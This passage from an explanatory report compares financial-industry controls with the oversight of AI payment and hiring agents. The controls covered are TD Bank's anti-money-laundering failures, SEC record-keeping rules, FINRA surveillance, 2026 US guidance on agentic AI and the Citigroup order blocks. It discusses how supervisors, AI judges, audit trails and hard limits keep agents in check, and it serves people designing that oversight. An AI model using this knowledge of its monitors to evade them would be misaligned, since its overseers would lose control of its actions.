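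TD also let its existing scenarios become outdated. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 scenarios, although its staff knew that below-the-line testing could show whether a threshold was too high. Three money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. One man deposited more than $1 million in cash on some days and gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

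TD's auditors and consultants had found many of the weaknesses. Internal auditors reported in 2018 that the bank was using an outdated list of high-risk countries, and in 2020 that many reviews of its scenarios had been outstanding since 2017. The bank's boards knew about the 2020 findings, which were still unresolved a year later. Three outside consultants also criticised the programme. But the 2018 and 2020 audit findings concerned the quality of the scenarios and did not address the 92% of transactions that never reached them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which regulates national banks, also listed independent testing among the programme's deficiencies.

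Employees had pointed out the larger gap several times and unsuccessfully proposed automated monitoring to close it. TD's managers wanted every department's budget to stay flat, and the bank spent less on US anti-money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018 while its profits rose by about 26%. The bank pleaded guilty, although one employee had blamed the lack of new scenarios on problems installing the monitoring software.

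The case also shows how responsibility can be lost between people in one company. During 2020 the executive in charge of US compliance regularly received reports that singled out one network's unusual cheque purchases. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were also receiving them, but she was the only recipient. She also believed she was not responsible for problems with the monitoring technology, because the technology team reported to someone else.

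The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the Justice Department's share of the penalties at over $1.8 billion, and FinCEN added $1.3 billion. NJBIZ's *Feds, TD Bank reach $3B resolution in money laundering case* reports that regulators also capped the assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion. In 2013, TD had paid $37.5 million over earlier failures, but that penalty was evidently too small to make it fix the system.

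The bank also had to accept outside monitors, for three years under its agreement with the Justice Department and four years under its settlement with FinCEN. FinCEN's monitor oversees a full review of the programme and a search of old transactions for any that TD should have reported. A separate review examines which employees were involved or failed to raise concerns. These powers go well beyond an ordinary auditor's, and TD got a monitor only after the harm had occurred.

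The wholesaler's auditor can start by finding out which ways the agent can send money and what share of each the supervisor checks. This is simpler than measuring the supervisor's miss rate, and for payments, the auditor can use the bank statement.

### Records that regulators can reach

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep most records for three or six years, depending on the type, and to keep them easy to retrieve for the first two. The market access rule also requires a written description of the broker's controls, which Knight had failed to complete. Knight's description left out a major trading group, and reviewers spent much of their time filling in the gaps before they could test anything.

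For decades, a broker with electronic records had to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC gave brokers a choice:

- **Unalterable storage.** The original record stays as it was until its retention period ends.
- **An audit trail.** Someone can change or delete a record, but the system keeps the time of each change, the identity of the person who made it where applicable, and enough information to recreate the original.

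Suppose a clerk changes $18,400 to $8,400 in the wholesaler's log. Unalterable storage would prevent the change. An audit trail would allow it but show both amounts, the time and the clerk's name. The audit trail works better with ordinary business software because staff correct mistakes all the time, but the auditor has to trust the system that writes it. Storing a daily fingerprint with the wholesaler's accountant would reduce the need for that trust.

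Neither option can preserve a record that never enters the system. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent on personal devices, including over WhatsApp. Similarly, even a perfect hash chain offers no protection against a payment that the supervisor never logs.

Rule 17a-4 deals more directly with a firm that refuses to hand over its records. Before the 2022 changes, a broker that stored records electronically had to appoint an outside party that could retrieve them. That party promised regulators in writing that it would provide the records if the broker did not. A broker can now instead appoint a senior executive, who must have independent access to the records. Brokers had complained that giving an outsider this access created a security risk.

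The complaint was reasonable, but an executive also depends on the broker for a salary. If the wholesaler's supplier holds the log, the wholesaler would probably prefer an outside party, since it would need the records in a dispute with the supplier. It could limit the security risk by encrypting the entries and giving the outside party a key to use only under conditions set in the contract.

### Exchanges that hire FINRA

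US stock exchanges have a legal duty to enforce their own rules and securities law among their members. Many pay FINRA to do some of this work, including searching trading data for signs of manipulation, but the exchanges remain legally responsible for it. The SEC can also approve an arrangement in which FINRA takes over the legal responsibility along with the work for firms that belong to both FINRA and the exchange.

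FINRA can combine data from several exchanges, which helps it detect schemes that no single exchange can see in full. For example, a trader can place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another. The security company in the wholesaler's case could similarly spot the same fraud at 40 customers.

Paying a contractor also partly separates enforcement from an exchange's interest in keeping its members happy. In 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange $6 million, partly because its staff had not properly enforced short-selling rules against a member firm. The staff had even helped the firm by editing its response to an SEC investigation. FINRA also has a conflict of interest, because exchanges can end their contracts with it. The New York Stock Exchange hired it for market surveillance in 2010 and took much of the work back at the start of 2016. But FINRA has its own powers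 over brokers and is overseen by the SEC, so it depends less on any one exchange than an ordinary supplier would.

FINRA monitors orders and trades for patterns, while the broker decides whether each order may go ahead. The broker is responsible for the order and can act within a fraction of a second. US markets therefore give an outsider the slower work that benefits from seeing many firms' data. This fits the evidence that outside auditors are easier to justify than outside supervisors.

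### What US regulators say about AI agents in 2026

FINRA's annual report for 2026, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. According to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, it confirms that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the practices FINRA describes for monitoring generative AI, including logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors.

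The report also covers firms that use AI in their own supervision, which is similar to using an AI judge. DLA Piper (2025) explains that such a firm's procedures may need to consider the model's reliability and accuracy, and that FINRA warns against setting up the technology and forgetting about it.

FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve people, and how to track the agent's decisions and restrict its actions. FINRA published a further post on agents on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* gives the example of agents that devise trading strategies and carry them out with varying human oversight. Like the FCA's 2026 paper in the UK, these publications create no new rules. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic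 AI, seeks member firms' feedback* notes that FINRA was still asking firms about their experience.

Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. For 15 years they validated these models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for people who did not build or use a model to challenge its design, monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the OCC's equivalent, Bulletin 2011-12, was also withdrawn. A supplier that advertises compliance with either document is citing an out-of-date standard.

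The new guidance still calls for independent challenge and supplier oversight, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism."

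It also leaves out the technology that matters most here. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. If a bank used an agent to make payments, the effect would be uneven:

| Part of the system | Covered by the April 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| The payments agent | No |
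| A supervisor that uses a language model as judge | No |
| A conventional machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud | Yes |

Leung reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models separately. Until they issue something more specific, the guidance is most detailed about the technology that banks already understand best. Other duties still apply, so a bank that used a language model to look for money laundering would need independent testing of its programme.

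### Where the comparison breaks down

A broker has to register with the SEC, admit inspectors and produce its records on demand, and it can lose the right to trade. Banks have examiners and can face criminal charges. The wholesaler needs no licence to use a payments agent, and no official will ask to see the agent's supervisor layer. The wholesaler's bank and insurer can demand an audit report, but they normally can't interview its staff or fine it.

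Regulators would also struggle to extend these inspections to every business that uses an agent. In 2010 the SEC estimated that the market access rule would apply to about 1,295 brokers, which is few enough for an agency to inspect.

The TD case gives reason to doubt that these powers are enough, even where regulators have all of them. Regulators penalised the bank in 2013, examined it repeatedly and reported problems to it, but the worst gap lasted until 2024. A bank or insurer can put less pressure on the wholesaler, so it would presumably achieve less, at least when fixing the supervisor costs more than leaving it alone.

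The wholesaler has an incentive to stop bad payments that TD lacked, because it loses $18,400 each time it pays a fraudster, whereas a bank can earn fees on laundered money. Its payments agent is therefore more like Knight's router, where the likely causes of failure are poor testing and carelessness. Its hiring agent is more like TD's monitoring, because a mistake harms rejected applicants and the wholesaler may never hear about it. Outside inspection would therefore add more for the hiring agent than for the payments agent.

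Finance also has natural points for checking transactions. Every order on an exchange carries a broker's identifier, so the exchange knows whom to hold responsible or cut off. A company's bank account works in a similar way for payments. But when an agent edits files or sends emails under an employee's login, the recipient may not know that an agent was involved, and the agent's actions may not all pass through a single point.

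Enforcement cases also underreport how often these controls succeed, because regulators do not publish a case about each bad order that a broker stopped. A partial success at Citigroup became public only because part of the order got through. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. They displayed warnings about the rest, but the trader overrode them, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined it about £62 million. The block worked without anyone's help, while the warnings depended on a person reading them, so the wholesaler should make its daily maximum a hard limit that a clerk cannot override.
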